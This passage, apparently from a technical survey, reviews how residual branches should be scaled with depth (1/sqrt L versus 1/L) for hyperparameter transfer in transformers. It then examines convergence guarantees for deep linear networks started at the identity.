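Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, reconcile the two rules by analysing one gradient step in linear residual networks. With one matrix per branch, their conditions allow both $1/\sqrt L$ and $1/L$, and do not determine which is better. With two or more matrices, the joint term must also contribute order $1/L$, which leaves only $1/L$.

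The largest tests on language models support $1/L$. Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that only $\alpha=1$ kept the best step size and initial weight scale the same across depths. They also compared the rules in models with 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the input and output layers. The table gives the training computation each rule saved relative to μP without depth scaling.

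| Branch factor | Best shape (32 layers) | Deepest model (179 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt L$ | −19.6% | −23.7% |
| $1/L$ | 11.8% | 34.4% |

These savings come from a loss curve fitted to only three model sizes. Zheng and colleagues also found that $1/L$ kept the best settings stable in smaller language models, where the $1/\sqrt L$ rule often failed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports success with $1/L$ for several training methods and for depths from 3 to 192 layers.

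Other experiments show less need for the $1/L$ factor. In *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023), the best step size carried over between depths when branches were scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, in ordinary residual networks and vision transformers. Yang and colleagues found that step sizes scaled like $1/\sqrt L$ suited their language models at the end of training but not halfway through, and warned that the rule was likely to be brittle. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best step size hardly depended on how the branches were scaled. The training method and normalisation layers evidently have some of the same effect as the branch factor. The evidence favours $1/L$ for transformers but does not settle the choice for branches with one matrix.

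Limits during training also exist under $1/L$. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, distinguishes the width $D$ of the main signal from the width $M$ inside each branch. He proved that with $D$ fixed, depth alone is enough for training to approach a limit, whatever the value of $M$. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let all three sizes grow. For nonlinear branches with two matrices and clipped gradients, the error after a fixed number of steps is at most of order

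$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D},$$

provided that $D$ grows no faster than $M$ and that $M$ is at least of order $\ln L$. The hidden constant grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps, so the bound is of little use for long training runs.

### Starting at the identity

With $a=0$, every layer starts as the identity, and so does the end-to-end matrix $P$. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that training amounts to moving $P$ towards a target matrix $\Phi$. Bartlett and others proved in 2018 that gradient descent then converges geometrically if the initial loss is close enough to its minimum, or if $\Phi$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues.

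When $\Phi$ is symmetric, all the layers stay equal and keep the eigenvectors of $\Phi$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda>0$, each layer's factor moves steadily from 1 to $\lambda^{1/L}$. If $\lambda$ is negative, the factor shrinks towards zero, where the gradient vanishes if there are at least two layers. With small steps, a network that starts exactly at the identity therefore never learns the target $-I$ and ends up mapping every input to zero.

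Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved a more general theorem with two conditions on the start. Write $V_l$ for the full matrix of layer $l$, which is $I+aW_l$ in a residual network, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Then $V_{l+1}^TV_{l+1}$ must be close to $V_lV_l^T$ for every pair of neighbouring layers, and for some $c>0$

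$$\|P-\Phi\|_F\leq s_{\min}(\Phi)-c,$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. The second condition ensures that every matrix at least as close to $\Phi$ as the starting point has singular values of at least $c$. As long as the loss falls, $P$ cannot lose rank, and its gradient cannot vanish before it reaches the target. Arora and colleagues give examples in which training fails when either condition does not hold.

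Identity initialisation satisfies the first condition exactly. If $\Phi$ lies at distance $r$ from the identity, its smallest singular value is at least $1-r$, so the second condition holds with $c=1-2r$ whenever $r<0.5$. This neighbourhood of the identity is small because differences in all the entries contribute to the distance. At width 100, multiplying every input by 1.05 gives $r=0.5$.

The guaranteed convergence is also too slow to be practical. For ten layers of width 100 and a target at distance 0.25, the theorem allows step sizes up to about $3\times10^{-14}$. At that step size, it guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of $e$ only after about $10^{14}$ steps. Near the identity, much larger steps of order $1/L$ should work, as in a wide plain network.

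The theorem does not cover the random residual networks that people train. The average of $\|P-I\|_F^2$ is $n\big[(1+a^2)^L-1\big]$, so at width and depth 100 the starting matrix is typically at distance 13 from the identity with $a=1/\sqrt L$ and at distance 1 with $a=1/L$. The second condition requires a distance below 1 even when the target is the identity. The first condition fails by far more. With $a=1/L$, $V_{l+1}^TV_{l+1}$ and $V_lV_l^T$ differ by about 0.2, but the theorem's limit for this target is below $10^{-10}$.
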